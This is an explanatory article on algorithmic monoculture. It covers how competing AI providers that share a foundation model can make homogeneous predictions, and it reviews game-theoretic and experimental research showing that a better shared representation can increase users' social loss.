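# Homogeneous predictions among competing AI providers that share a foundation model, and their social costs

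## What does it mean for competing AI providers to become homogeneous?

Companies that sell competing AI products often build them from the same base model, the same training data or the same vendor's scores. Their products can then give the same answers, including wrong ones, so a customer who gets a bad result from one company may get it from its rivals too. Researchers use the term algorithmic monoculture for many companies or institutions relying on the same algorithm, or on algorithms that share parts. The opposite is polyculture, where each relies on an independent method.

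Competition normally protects customers because they can switch providers. That protection weakens when every provider fails them in the same way. A related problem arises when firms use algorithms to choose among people. If many employers screen applicants with the same software, one unlucky score can lead all of them to reject the same person.

### From a shared model to a prediction

Suppose three rival companies each sell a phone app for people with skin complaints. The user photographs a rash, and the app answers either "harmless" or "see a doctor". In this literature, such companies are providers because they offer predictions to users and compete for those users.

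None of the three app companies can afford to train an image model from scratch, so each starts from a foundation model, a large model that another company has already trained on a huge, general collection of material. That first stage of training is called pretraining. All three download the same open-weight model, one whose developer has published the weights (the numerical values that training produced) so that anyone can run or alter them on their own machines.

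The foundation model turns each photograph into a long list of numbers, called its representation. Each company collects photographs that doctors have labelled and trains a predictor, a rule that turns a representation into an answer. It can train only the predictor and leave the foundation model unchanged, or it can also fine-tune the foundation model, which means training it further on the rash photographs. Fine-tuning changes the representations, and companies that fine-tune on different photographs end up with somewhat different ones, so starting from the same foundation model does not guarantee identical products.

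A representation also limits accuracy. Suppose the numbers are enough to determine the right answer for 80% of photographs. The other 20% all receive nearly the same numbers, although 70% of those rashes are harmless and 30% need a doctor. No predictor can tell them apart, so the best it can do is answer "harmless" every time, which is wrong for 30% of that 20%, or 6% of all photographs. This 6% is the Bayes risk, the lowest error rate that any single predictor could reach with a given representation. Formally, it is the average over *Z* of 1 − max P(*Y* = *y* | *Z*), where *Z* is the representation, *Y* is the right answer, and the maximum is over the possible answers *y*. A better foundation model would lower the Bayes risk by distinguishing some of these rashes.

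Bayes risk describes a single predictor, but users' experience depends on all three apps together. If each app had a 6% error rate and their errors were independent, all three would fail the same user in about 2 cases out of 10,000. If all three use the best predictor for the same representation, they fail the same 600 users out of 10,000. Their errors are correlated, meaning that they fall on the same cases more often than independent errors would. Those 600 people suffer a systemic failure, which means they get the bad outcome from every system they encounter.

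Social loss is the average error that users suffer after each has chosen a provider, and lower social loss means higher social welfare. With three identical apps it is 6%, because switching helps nobody. If one company instead answers "see a doctor" for all the confusable rashes, its own error rate rises to 14%, but at least one app now gets each user's case right. Social loss could then fall to zero if people with recurring rashes try the apps and settle on the one that has worked for them.

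Whether a company would ever choose the less accurate predictor depends on the equilibrium, where no competitor can gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium may not be good for anyone else, or even for the competitors. In some models of this kind of competition, a better representation increases users' social loss.

### Where the word comes from

*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) gives the usual definition of algorithmic monoculture, a state in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. A decision-maker is a firm or public body, such as an employer or a lender, that uses an algorithm to choose among people. The paper traces the idea from farming through computer security to credit. In farming, a monoculture is a landscape planted with one crop, where a single pathogen can destroy the whole harvest. Computer security borrowed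 the comparison because a flaw in a program that everyone runs exposes everyone. The legal scholars Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale then applied it to credit, where lenders' methods of assessing borrowers had converged and failed together when the economy worsened.

Kleinberg and Raghavan also proved that a shared algorithm can do harm in ordinary conditions. Two firms that both adopt a more accurate hiring algorithm can end up with worse hires than if each had kept its own less accurate judgement. The farming analogy leaves out this harm, because it suggests that a shared method does better in ordinary years and much worse in the year of the blight.

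Their definition covers only firms that use exactly the same algorithm, but much of the sharing in machine learning is looser. Bommasani, Creel and colleagues (2022) therefore widened the term in *Picking on the Same Person* to include systems built in similar ways. They hypothesized that the more components deployed systems share, the more often they will fail the same people. In an interview for Smith's *Algorithmic Monoculture in Hiring* (2026), the philosopher Kathleen Creel described the looser form as the more typical one.

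In the same interview, her co-author Sarah Bana, who studies labour markets, used "monoculture" more broadly, for any circumstance in which algorithms produce similar outcomes. But if similar outcomes are part of the definition, nobody can ask whether monoculture causes them. It is safer to use the word only for the shared construction and to measure coinciding errors separately.

### Three routes to the same answer

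The simplest way for firms to become homogeneous is to use the same system. If a vendor sells one screening tool to several clients, they all receive the same score for the same person. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of HireVue, a hiring-software company that in 2021 reported 700 client companies, including more than 30% of the Fortune 100. They caution that sharing a vendor does not prove that clients make the same decisions, because the vendor may customise its algorithm for each client, and a client may combine the score with other information.

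More often, firms share a component and build the rest themselves. The three rash apps share a base model. Other companies share training data, or buy features from a vendor and train their own predictors on them. The hiring-software company pymetrics, whose records Bana and her colleagues analysed, worked in roughly this way. Every applicant played the same fixed set of games, but the model that judged the results was trained on each employer's current staff. No employer's model can recover information about an applicant that the games fail to capture.

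Some shared components aren't apparent from a product's name. The House investigation discussed below cites federal findings that major Chinese developers collected answers from leading American models to reproduce their capabilities. A company that picks a Chinese base model to differ from a rival using an American one may therefore still indirectly share some of that rival's training material.

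Systems that share no components can also converge. Bommasani and colleagues note that human hiring managers often agreed long before hiring software existed, because their companies needed the same skills or because the managers held the same prejudices. But they never agreed completely. The paper cites a study by Kline and colleagues in which 21% of firms accounted for 46% of the racial bias in interview decisions, so applicants could still apply to some fairer firms. Competition can also make providers converge, since each has reason to serve the same large majority of users.

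Competing systems can also agree because they are accurate. If two systems are each right 99% of the time on questions with one right answer, they must agree on at least 98% of those questions, and no one should want them to agree less. Raw agreement between products is therefore weak evidence of a problem, since the harm comes from products being wrong on the same questions.

The remedy for homogeneity depends on its cause. Breaking up a dominant vendor would help with identical systems, but it would do little about rivals that share a base model, and nothing about companies that independently arrive at the same answer because it is the most profitable.

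### Who stands to lose

The people using the rash apps can switch providers, but switching doesn't help them if no other app is better. Social loss measures how badly these users fare when they can choose among providers.

Employers, lenders and other decision-makers care instead about the quality of the people they select. Kleinberg and Raghavan give each candidate a value that is the same for any firm, and define social welfare as the sum of the values of everyone hired. With two firms, one vacancy each and candidates worth 10, 8 and 5, the best possible total is 18. If a shared ranking wrongly puts the candidate worth 5 in second place, one firm hires that person and the total drops to 15.

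Social welfare here counts candidates only if they are hired. Suppose the second and third candidates were both worth 8, and the shared ranking always placed the third one last. Social welfare would stay at 18 in every round, even though one capable person would never be hired. Kleinberg and Raghavan acknowledge this kind of exclusion as a serious harm distinct from the one they model. Bommasani and colleagues focus on it, and their measures count the failures that applicants experience. Applicants also cannot choose different software as users can, because the employer chooses it.

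Evidence about one group therefore does not carry over to another. A shared algorithm could improve every employer's hires and still lead them all to reject the same applicants. The groups can also overlap. When an app misdiagnoses a user's rash, for example, that person is both the app's user and the one whose case it got wrong.

### How common sharing is

On 20 November 2026, the Republican chairmen of two US House committees published an investigation of American companies that build on Chinese open-weight models. The chairmen found that both start-ups and Fortune 500 companies were adopting these models because they are cheap, effective and easy to customise, as Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*. The chairmen were worried about security and dependence on China, but their inquiry also gives an unusually close view of the models on which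 commercial products are built.

IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) describes how the three companies examined use Chinese models. Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen, a model family from the Chinese company Alibaba, and Chinese models help it handle about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. The delivery company DoorDash has deployed 25 Chinese model families. Anysphere, the maker of the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base from Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, and the public learned of this only after an independent developer identified the base. Airbnb and DoorDash told the committees that they had paid the Chinese developers nothing, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely companies use these models. In their foreword, published by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), the chairmen stress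 that a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and pass it on inside other products without disclosing its origin.

Some developers of open models label the base model they used, which lets researchers count how often each base is chosen. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main platform for publishing open models, and recorded which of them other developers built on. Qwen's share of new fine-tunes and other adaptations rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. The share for Meta's Llama family, an earlier favourite, peaked at 44% in August 2024 and then fell to 11%.

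The running total is less clear because it depends on what counts as a derivative. In March 2026, Hugging Face (2026) counted more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or more than 200,000 including every model with a Qwen tag. Its summer report, quoted by Constellation Research, gave 151,448, compared with 82,506 for Google's models. *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google* (Rai, 2026) reports that Alibaba's own figure that August was more than 300,000. *Hugging Face报告* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Ifeng), reports that Hugging Face's count had passed 170,000 by the end of November. That is about 6% of the platform's three million public models. Lambert and Brand's figure of 69% is much higher because it covers a single month's new adaptations, and only those whose base was on their list of language models.

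American developers of large models build on the same pool of models. Hugging Face found that most open models above 100 billion parameters released in the United States in the first seven months of 2026 derived from Chinese ones, according to 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), in *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”*. Some of these are fine-tunes, but others are the same model compressed or converted for particular chips, which makes them closer to copies than to competitors.

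*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre et al., 2025) found that downloads of open models were highly concentrated before late 2022 and that concentration then fell, steeply in early 2024, as thousands of community members published their own variants. Many of these new publishers adapt and redistribute someone else's base model, so a market can have many publishers whose models derive from far fewer base models.

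A count of fine-tunes does not measure use either. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, Lambert and Brand found traffic to open models more evenly split, with DeepSeek at 31% and Xiaomi at 27% in January 2026. All these counts leave out closed models, which companies rent and cannot download, though these are widely used. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) found that 44% of the 2026 research papers that used a single model family used an open-weight one, and half of those used Qwen. For closed models, *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes a handful of well-funded organisations that dominate the development of the most advanced models, and customers who find it costly to move a product from one model to another.

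These figures show that common ancestry is widespread, but they do not measure what matters most here, how many direct rivals in one market share a base. Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere do not compete with one another, so no customer meets the same wrong answer at all three. Within a single market, the overlap is hard to see even for a careful buyer. Before the outside developer's discovery, a programmer who wanted a second opinion on Composer 2's code could have picked another tool built on the same Moonshot model with no way of knowing it.

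## Why would providers with the same representation make the same predictions?

The three rash apps share a representation, but each company can still choose its own answer for the confusable photographs. Its choice depends on which answer brings in more users.

*Improved Bayes Risk Can Yield Reduced Social Welfare Under Competition* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and colleagues, 2023) mathematically models how competing providers choose their predictions. In the model, providers all give the same answer when the alternative would be right for too few users to be worth offering. A better foundation model can make such cases more common, and so raise users' social loss even while making every provider more accurate.

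### The rules of the competition

The model has *m* ≥ 2 providers and a large population of users. Each user has a representation *x* and a right answer *y*, called a label. All providers see the same *x* for a given user. They don't see the user's *y*, but they know how often each label is right among users with the same *x*.

Each provider first chooses a predictor. In the simplest version of the model, this can be any rule, however complicated, that assigns an answer to each representation. Each user then picks at random among the providers whose answers are right for them, or among all providers if none is right. A provider's payoff is its market share, the fraction of users who pick it. Because every user picks a provider, the market shares add up to one, and a provider can grow only by taking users from its rivals.

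Users do not need to know the right answer beforehand, because they can find the best provider by trying several, like the people with recurring rashes. In a fuller version of the model, users sometimes misjudge the providers and only tend to choose the better one. This version approaches the simple one as their mistakes become negligible. Providers can also look for a profitable predictor by trial and error. They can run A/B tests, which show different versions of a product to different users and compare the results, or collect more data on users whom their rivals serve badly.

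Much of this set-up comes from *Regression Equilibrium* (Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz, 2019), which studied providers that compete to predict numbers, such as the selling price of an apartment. Each user accepts any prediction close enough to the true value. In one example, the standard line of best fit, which minimises squared errors, satisfies only 20% of users, while a line that ignores the upward trend in the data satisfies 60%. A provider that wants customers may therefore mispredict some cases on purpose. Jagadeesan and colleagues kept the competition for users but asked how those users fare as the shared representation improves.

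### When it pays to agree

Since a provider can choose its answer for each representation separately, the competition splits into one contest for each *x*. Take a single *x* with two possible answers, and let α be the fraction of users with that *x* for whom the less likely answer is right. By definition α is at most one half, and the Bayes risk is the average of α over the population.

Suppose all *m* providers give the more likely answer. Users have no reason to prefer one to another, so each provider gets 1/*m* of them. If one provider switched to the less likely answer, it would lose the users for whom the more likely answer is right to the other providers, but it would win everyone for whom the less likely answer is right, because no other provider offers it. Its share would then be α, the fraction of users for whom the less likely answer is right. Switching therefore increases its share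 if α is above 1/*m* and reduces it if α is below 1/*m*.

For the rash apps, only the confusable photographs matter, and 30% of those rashes need a doctor. When all three apps answer "harmless", each gets a third of the users with these photographs. An app that switched to "see a doctor" would get only 30% of them, so no app switches, and the social loss stays at 6% of all photographs.

A fourth app would change the result. If all four gave the same answer, each company would get 25% of these users, so one of them would do better by switching to "see a doctor" and taking the 30%. The other three would share the remaining 70%, or about 23% each. None of them would switch too, because two apps answering "see a doctor" would get only 15% each. Every user could then find an app that was right, and the social loss would fall to zero.

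When α is below 1/*m*, agreement is stable, and Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that it is also the only stable outcome. Suppose a provider's rivals disagree. If the provider gives the more likely answer, it shares that answer's users with at most *m* − 2 rivals, so it gets more than 1/*m* of all users. If it gives the less likely answer, it gets at most α, which is below 1/*m*. Now suppose all its rivals give the less likely answer. The provider can then give the more likely one and take more than half the users alone. The more likely answer is therefore the better choice whatever the rivals do.

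When α is above 1/*m*, the providers cannot all settle on the same answer. If they all gave the likely answer, one would switch to earn α, and if they all gave the unlikely one, one would switch to earn the even larger 1 − α. The game always has an equilibrium in which each provider sticks to one answer, so in that equilibrium the providers must be split between the two answers.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that such an equilibrium exists by adapting an argument from Ben-Porat and Tennenholtz. They construct a potential function, a single quantity that rises by exactly the amount a provider gains whenever it makes a profitable switch. There are only finitely many ways to assign answers to providers, so the quantity cannot rise forever, and eventually no provider can gain by switching.

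The social loss follows directly. Where the providers split, both answers are on offer and every user can find the right one, so nobody suffers an error. Where they agree, a fraction α of the users gets the wrong answer from all of them. Averaging over the population gives

social loss = E[ α(*x*) · 1{α(*x*) < 1/*m*} ],

where E means the average over users, and the term in braces counts as 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it does not. In words, the social loss is the average of α, with α replaced by zero wherever the providers disagree. If α equals 1/*m* exactly, a provider is indifferent between the two answers. Both outcomes are then possible, so the formula leaves that case out.

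### How a better representation can hurt users

Jagadeesan and colleagues illustrate the formula with three providers and two labels. Label 1 is right for 60% of users and label 0 for the other 40%. With three providers, the threshold is one third.

At first, the representation contains no information, so the providers cannot tell users apart. The best single predictor answers 1 for everyone and is wrong for 40% of them, a Bayes risk of 0.4. Because 0.4 is above one third, the three providers give different answers. Two answer 1 and get 30% of the users each, while the third answers 0 and gets 40%. The third provider has the largest market share even though it is wrong for 60% of users and its rivals are wrong for only 40%. The social loss is zero because every user can choose a provider that gives the right answer.

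A better foundation model now sorts the users into two groups of equal size. In group A, label 0 is right for 60% of users and label 1 for 40%. In group B, label 1 is right for 80% and label 0 for 20%. The best single predictor assigns 0 to group A and 1 to group B. Its error rate is the average of 40% and 20%, so the Bayes risk has fallen to 0.3.

In group A, the less likely answer is still right for 40% of people, so the providers still give different answers and everyone can find the right one. In group B, it is right for only 20%. A provider that offered it would get 20% of the group, less than the third it gets by agreeing with the others. All three therefore answer 1, and one in five members of group B gets the wrong answer from every provider. Group B is half the population, so the social loss rises from 0 to 0.1.

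Each provider has become more accurate. The two that answered 1 for everyone had an error rate of 40%. If both now answer 0 for group A, their error rate falls to 30%, and the third provider's falls from 60% to 40%. But the members of group B who need the answer 0 are worse off. Under the poorer representation, they were part of a minority large enough for one provider to serve. The better representation groups them with similar people who need a different answer, and they are too few in that group to attract a provider.

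The users in this example would still be worse off with a monopoly, because a single provider with the better representation would fail 30% of them, while the three competitors together fail 10%. In this model, competition never does worse than a single provider with the same representation, because the formula averages the same values of α as the Bayes risk does but sets some of them to zero. The harm comes from improving the representation while the number of competitors stays the same.

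### How the number of providers changes the result

With two equal providers, the threshold is one half, and α cannot exceed it. Except in exact ties, the providers always give the same answer, and the social loss equals the Bayes risk. Users gain nothing from a second provider but benefit from every improvement in the representation.

Harold Hotelling published a similar result in 1929 about two shops on a street. If customers live evenly along the street and walk to the nearer shop, both shops end up side by side in the middle, because a shop that moved away would leave its rival with more than half the customers. Hotelling saw an "undue tendency for competitors to imitate each other", as quoted in the teaching note *Hotelling's Law*. The two identical predictors correspond to the two shops in the middle.

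With predictors, however, the result depends on what users do when every provider's prediction for them is wrong. Einav and Rosenfeld (2025), in *A Market for Accuracy*, assume that these users choose no provider. Under that assumption, even two equal providers make different predictions wherever α is above one third.

Agreement is less profitable when there are more providers, because each gets a smaller share of the users served by the common answer. The table shows the social loss when all users have the same representation. The representation improves from left to right, and the Bayes risk falls with α.

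| Providers | Threshold (1/*m*) | α = 0.45 | α = 0.30 | α = 0.22 | α = 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.15 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With three or more providers, the loss is zero until α drops below the threshold, then jumps to almost 1/*m* and declines as the representation improves further. With ten providers, the jump lies beyond the last column. Adding competitors delays the jump until the representation is better and makes it smaller. The social loss can't exceed 1/*m*, so with ten providers at most a tenth of users can get the wrong answer.

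With many providers, the split between the two answers also begins to resemble the split in the population. If there are ten providers and α is 0.3, seven give the more likely answer and three give the less likely one, so each gets a tenth of the users.

The same improvement can help users in one market and harm them in another. Suppose a new foundation model lets the rash apps recognise some of the serious cases among the confusable photographs, equal to 2.5% of all photographs. The remaining confusable photographs make up 17.5% of the total, and a fifth of those rashes need a doctor, so the Bayes risk falls from 6% to 3.5%. With three apps, which make the same predictions as each other both before and after the change, the social loss falls by the same amount. With four apps, the social loss rises from zero to 3.5%, because the remaining serious cases are now too rare for any app to cater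 to them.

The Bayes risk alone therefore cannot predict how users will fare. Consider two representations that both have a Bayes risk of 10%. In the first, every user is a fairly easy case with α = 0.1. Three providers would make the same prediction for every user, and the social loss would be 10%. In the second, three quarters of users have α = 0 and the rest have α = 0.4. The providers would differ in their predictions for the uncertain quarter, and the social loss would be zero. For the same Bayes risk, users do better when the uncertainty is concentrated in a few very doubtful cases than when it is spread across many easier ones.

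Jagadeesan and colleagues also tested representations that improve gradually. In one test, each user's representation is a single number, near −1 for label 0 and near +1 for label 1, plus random noise. With a lot of noise, the two clusters overlap almost completely, so nearly every user has an α close to 0.4, and three or more providers split. With very little noise, almost no users are doubtful cases. The social loss is close to zero at both extremes and higher in between.

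In another test, the providers see zero to four measurements of each user. Both labels are equally common, so with no measurements α is 0.5 for everyone, and there is no social loss with three or more providers. Once the first measurement makes some users' labels fairly predictable, the providers agree about those users, and some of those users get wrong answers from every provider. Jagadeesan and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in experiments with pretrained image models, where the providers could use only simple predictors.

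### More than two possible answers

Many products choose among more than two answers. A video recommendation service, for example, may have dozens of genres to suggest, and each user wants one of them. The threshold works much the same way, but applies to each answer separately.

When *m* providers compete, at least one will offer any answer that is right for more than 1/*m* of the users with a given representation. The providers' market shares add up to one, so at least one provider has a share of 1/*m* or less. If nobody offered the answer, that provider could gain by offering it. So if one user in 20 wants a genre, some provider is certain to offer it once there are more than 20 providers.

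No provider offers a very rare answer, because it could earn more from the most common answer, even if it had to share those users with all its rivals. Jagadeesan and colleagues prove this for answers that are right for less than *c*/*m* of the users, where *c* is the accuracy of the best single predictor on the representation where that accuracy is lowest. Their result does not determine whether providers offer answers that are right for between *c*/*m* and 1/*m* of the users, so with many answers it gives a range for the social loss instead of an exact value.

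A better representation can still increase the social loss. For example, five providers might choose among three answers, one right for 56% of users and the other two for 22% each. The Bayes risk is 44%, but the social loss is zero because 22% is more than one fifth, so at least one provider offers each answer. If a better representation makes the two rarer answers right for only 9% of users each, the Bayes risk falls to 18%, but providers stop offering those answers and the social loss rises to 18%.

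When only two answers are possible, a user who distrusts the common one can guess the other. But trying dozens of genres would take too long, so a genre that no provider suggests is effectively out of the user's reach, as Jagadeesan and colleagues point out.

### When one provider is better known

In all these cases, users who find two providers equally good are equally likely to choose either. In real markets, they may favour the more familiar one. Jagadeesan and colleagues therefore give each provider a reputation, which determines how users split between providers that serve them equally well. They solve the case of two providers and two answers.

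Suppose the established provider has a reputation of 0.7 and its challenger has a reputation of 0.3. If both give the same answer, 70% of users go to the established provider and 30% to the challenger. If they give different answers, each user goes to the one that is right, regardless of reputation.

The challenger earns 0.3 by agreeing on the likely answer and α by giving the other one, so it agrees if α is below 0.3. At α = 0.29, for example, both providers give the likely answer and the social loss is 0.29.

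If α is above 0.3, the challenger wants the two answers to differ, because users then ignore its weaker reputation. The established provider wants them to match, because its reputation then gives it 70% of the market. Whatever pair of answers they choose, one provider would rather change, so there is no equilibrium in which both stick to a fixed answer. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, which means that each provider chooses its answer at random, with probabilities that its rival cannot exploit.

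At α = 0.4, the established provider gives the likely answer with probability 0.75 and the challenger gives it with probability 0.25. Both give the likely answer with probability 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, in which case no provider is right for 40% of users. Both give the unlikely answer with probability 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875, in which case no provider is right for the other 60%. The expected social loss is 0.1875 × 0.4 + 0.1875 × 0.6 = 0.1875.

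Improving the representation from α = 0.4 to α = 0.29 raises the social loss from 0.1875 to 0.29, an increase of more than half. In general, if *w* is the smaller reputation, the social loss is α when α is below *w*, and (α − *w*)(1 − *w* − α)/(1 − 2*w*)² when α is above *w*.

The imbalance in reputation can also help users, because it gives the weaker provider a reason to answer differently from its rival. Two equally well-known providers would both give the likely answer at α = 0.4, and 40% of users would get a wrong answer from both.

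With two unequal providers, the reversal is less common than with three or more, but it does appear when α changes for everybody at once. When Jagadeesan and colleagues reduced the noise or added measurements, as in the two tests above, every improvement in the representation also lowered the social loss. They leave open which other kinds of improvement would harm users in such a market.

### Monoculture as a result of competition

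In this model, providers with the same representation do not always make the same predictions. They have the same data and choose from the same predictors whether α is above or below the threshold. Their predictions become homogeneous when the representation is good enough that each provider, without copying or making an agreement with another, finds the minority too small to be worth serving.

Other accounts of monoculture assume sameness from the start. Kleinberg and Raghavan start from a single ranking that firms may adopt, and Bommasani and colleagues start from shared components. Jagadeesan and colleagues instead derive the sameness from the providers' incentives.

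*Market Games for Generative Models* (Wei, Shi and Zhang, 2026) extends this approach to companies that choose a finished model instead of training a predictor. Each platform picks one model from a common pool, and users go to the platform whose model suits them best. In the main example, two platforms compete for two equally large groups of users. The first model scores 0.90 with group A and 0.35 with group B, and the second scores 0.85 and 0.80. The platforms choose different models, so group A gets a quality of 0.90, group B gets 0.80, and average user welfare is 0.85.

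A third model that performs well for both groups then joins the pool. Both platforms switch to it, and average welfare falls to 0.84. Adding a good model can therefore leave users worse off even when the older models remain available, because no platform gains by going back to them. The decline here is small, and a single constructed example cannot show how often such declines happen.

The models' average quality does not determine whether the platforms choose the same model. Wei and colleagues compare their starting case with one in which the two models keep their average scores of 0.625 and 0.825, but the weaker one is no longer the best for either group. Both platforms then choose the stronger model. A platform chooses a weaker model only if some sizeable group prefers it, much as it gives a less likely answer only if enough users need it.

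Competition can also encourage providers to differ. Raghavan (2024), in *Competition and Diversity in Generative AI*, argues that producers who compete for customers or attention gain by making something new, so homogenisation is unlikely to last in competitive markets. The same incentive exists among the rash apps when a fourth company enters. But for predictions with a right answer, the incentive weakens as the representation improves, because fewer users need an answer that differs from the common one.

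Companies that share no model can converge for similar reasons. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) study developers of large language models who divide their investment among skills such as mathematics and coding to win as many head-to-head comparisons as possible. If the same investment gives every developer the same skills, there is an equilibrium in which they all build models with the same strengths. If each developer is much better than its rival at producing one skill, each can specialise in that skill.

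Even very different developers can end up with similar skills. In one example with two developers and two skills, the second skill counts for 65% of the score. The developers invest in different inputs because different ones work for them, but both become strong in the second skill and have almost the same balance of skills.

Raman and colleagues also looked at data from OpenRouter and LM Arena, a site that ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of answers. They found that developers improve most in the categories where they are behind, but keep some of their particular strengths. These results concern broad skills, though, and two models equally good at coding may still fail on different problems.

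## Does the result hold outside the simple model?

The threshold formula assumes that a provider can choose its answer for each representation separately. Real predictors rarely allow this. A linear predictor, for example, multiplies each number in the representation by a fixed weight and adds up the results. If a provider changes one weight to win over one group of users, it also changes its answers for others. The equilibrium then has no simple formula, so Jagadeesan and colleagues looked for it by simulation.

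The researchers first repeated their tests on artificial data, this time with linear predictors and users who sometimes picked the wrong provider. The social loss again rose at some points as the representation improved. They then ran tests on photographs.

### Experiments with pretrained image models

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, frogs, ships and trucks. Jagadeesan and colleagues treated each photograph as a user and its class as the right answer. In one task, providers had to name the class. In an easier one, they only had to separate cats, deer, dogs and frogs from the other six classes.

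The representations came from AlexNet, VGG16 and three sizes of ResNet. Other researchers had pretrained all five networks on ImageNet, a much larger collection. In each simulation, three to eight providers used the same network's representation, and each trained its own linear predictor on it.

The providers started with random weights and took turns adjusting them. Each provider moved in many small steps that each increased its market share, while its rivals' weights stayed fixed. The simulation stopped when a full round changed no provider's share by more than 0.1 percentage points. This procedure, called best-response dynamics, finds an approximate equilibrium, because small steps can miss a better set of weights far from the current one.

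In several cases, users did better with the representation that had the higher Bayes risk. Bayes risk here means the lowest error that any single linear predictor can achieve with a given representation.

| Task | Providers | Better for users | Lower Bayes risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two classes | 3 | VGG16 | AlexNet |
| Two classes | 5 and 8 | AlexNet | ResNet50 |
| Ten classes | 3 | VGG16 | AlexNet |
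| Ten classes | 3, 4, 5, 6 and 8 | ResNet18 | VGG16 |

Only one of the four rows shows technical progress hurting users. ResNet50, from 2016, has a lower Bayes risk than AlexNet, from 2012, but left users worse off. In the other three rows the newer network served users better, since VGG16 is newer than AlexNet and ResNet18 is newer than VGG16. Those rows show only that Bayes risk is a poor guide to how users fare.

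Which network is better for users also depends on how many providers build on it. Users did better with ResNet50 when there were three or four providers, and with AlexNet when there were five or eight.

The paper's main text gives 50,000 images for both tasks, but the appendix gives only the first 10,000 for the two-class task. The difference could matter because the providers trained and competed on the same images. AlexNet and VGG16 represent each image as 4,096 numbers, so a linear predictor has 4,096 weights and can come much closer to memorising 10,000 images than 50,000. Jagadeesan and colleagues reused the images to leave out the separate problem of how well a predictor works on new cases. Their results therefore show that the reversal can occur with real image features, but are weak evidence about its size in a real market.

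### Other data and learning methods

Einav and Rosenfeld found the reversal in a different kind of data. They used two sets of COMPAS records, which researchers use to predict whether criminal defendants will be arrested again, and the Adult dataset, which they use to predict income from census records. Because defendants don't choose who assesses them, the COMPAS records served only as test cases for a market in which users choose their provider.

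Between two and six providers competed, using linear predictors or one of two methods that combine many decision trees. Einav and Rosenfeld showed that a provider can pursue market share with ordinary training software if it gives each case the right weight. A case that no rival gets right has a weight of 1, because the provider would win that user outright. If one rival is right, the weight is 1/2, and if two are right, it is 1/3. Training on the weighted cases makes each provider put more emphasis on users whose cases its rivals get wrong.

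All the providers began with the same predictor, the most accurate one available, but settled on different ones after at most two rounds of retraining. In one of the COMPAS datasets, the number of users with at least one accurate provider rose by 28% with two linear providers and by 50% with six. In the Adult data, the gains were 17% and 23%. In one three-provider market, the provider with the largest share, 36%, was wrong about more than half of users. It did well because it was the only accurate provider for 28.5% of users.

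Better information reduced these gains. Competition led two providers to predictors that together served every user when they could use only two features of each person, but only 84% of users when they could use all the features. The extra features had helped users before the providers responded to one another.

Jagadeesan and colleagues found no such reversal with two equally well-known providers. The results differ because Einav and Rosenfeld assume that users choose no provider when every provider's prediction is wrong for them, so a provider can gain customers without taking them from its rival. With two available predictors, the providers choose different ones unless one predictor is the only correct one for more than twice as many users as the other.

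The perfect score with two features should be interpreted cautiously, however, because two providers could achieve it without any information about users if one always answered "yes" and the other always answered "no". Every user would then have an accurate provider, but only those who could tell which one it was would benefit.

### Can users tell who is right?

Einav and Rosenfeld suggest reading users' choices as the eventual result of reputation, advice from others and hindsight. This is more plausible for services people use often than for rare decisions. Users can judge a film recommendation soon after following it, but a person with a single worrying rash may not learn which app was right until it is too late to help.

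The result depends heavily on how users choose a provider, as the three-provider example from the previous section shows. In that example, a better representation raised the social loss from 0 to 0.1. If only some users can find a provider that is right for them and the others pick at random, the providers still choose the same answers, because the random users split evenly whatever the providers do.

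With the poorer representation, two providers answer 1 and one answers 0, although label 1 is right for 60% of users. A user who picks a provider at random gets the wrong answer with probability 0.6 × 1/3 + 0.4 × 2/3, or about 47%. With the better representation, that probability falls to 33%. The improvement lowers the error rate by 13 percentage points for users who pick at random, but raises it by 10 for users who can find the right provider. It makes users worse off on average only if more than about 57% of them can find the right provider.

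The experiments with photographs allowed users to make some mistakes, but only mild ones. When one provider had a 90% chance of being right and the other had an 80% chance, a simulated user chose the better one 73% of the time. When one was certainly right and the other certainly wrong, the user almost never chose the wrong one.

Wei and colleagues modeled platforms that pick from a pool of finished models, and they also considered users who choose imperfectly. They proved that such a market may have no equilibrium in which every platform sticks to one model, so platforms can keep switching in a cycle. However, their measure of welfare uses the quality of the best platform for each user, even if that user picks another, so it overstates how well users fare when they cannot judge quality.

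### What if providers use different models?

The assumption that providers share a representation, which improves for all of them at once, fits companies that build on the same foundation model without changing it. It fits less well when companies fine-tune the model heavily or start from different models.

Wei and colleagues tested the second kind of market with image generators. They trained one generator on CIFAR-10 and fine-tuned it into five variants, each specialising in a pair of classes. Six groups of simulated users wanted different mixtures of images, and three platforms chose which variants to offer.

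Adding a variant for ships and trucks, or one for birds and cats, made the platforms more varied. Adding another strong variant for cats and dogs made them more alike, because it was a close substitute for the leading model and the platforms converged on it. All five variants came from the same base, so a common origin did not by itself prevent variety. The effect of a new variant depended on whether it served someone whom the existing ones served badly.

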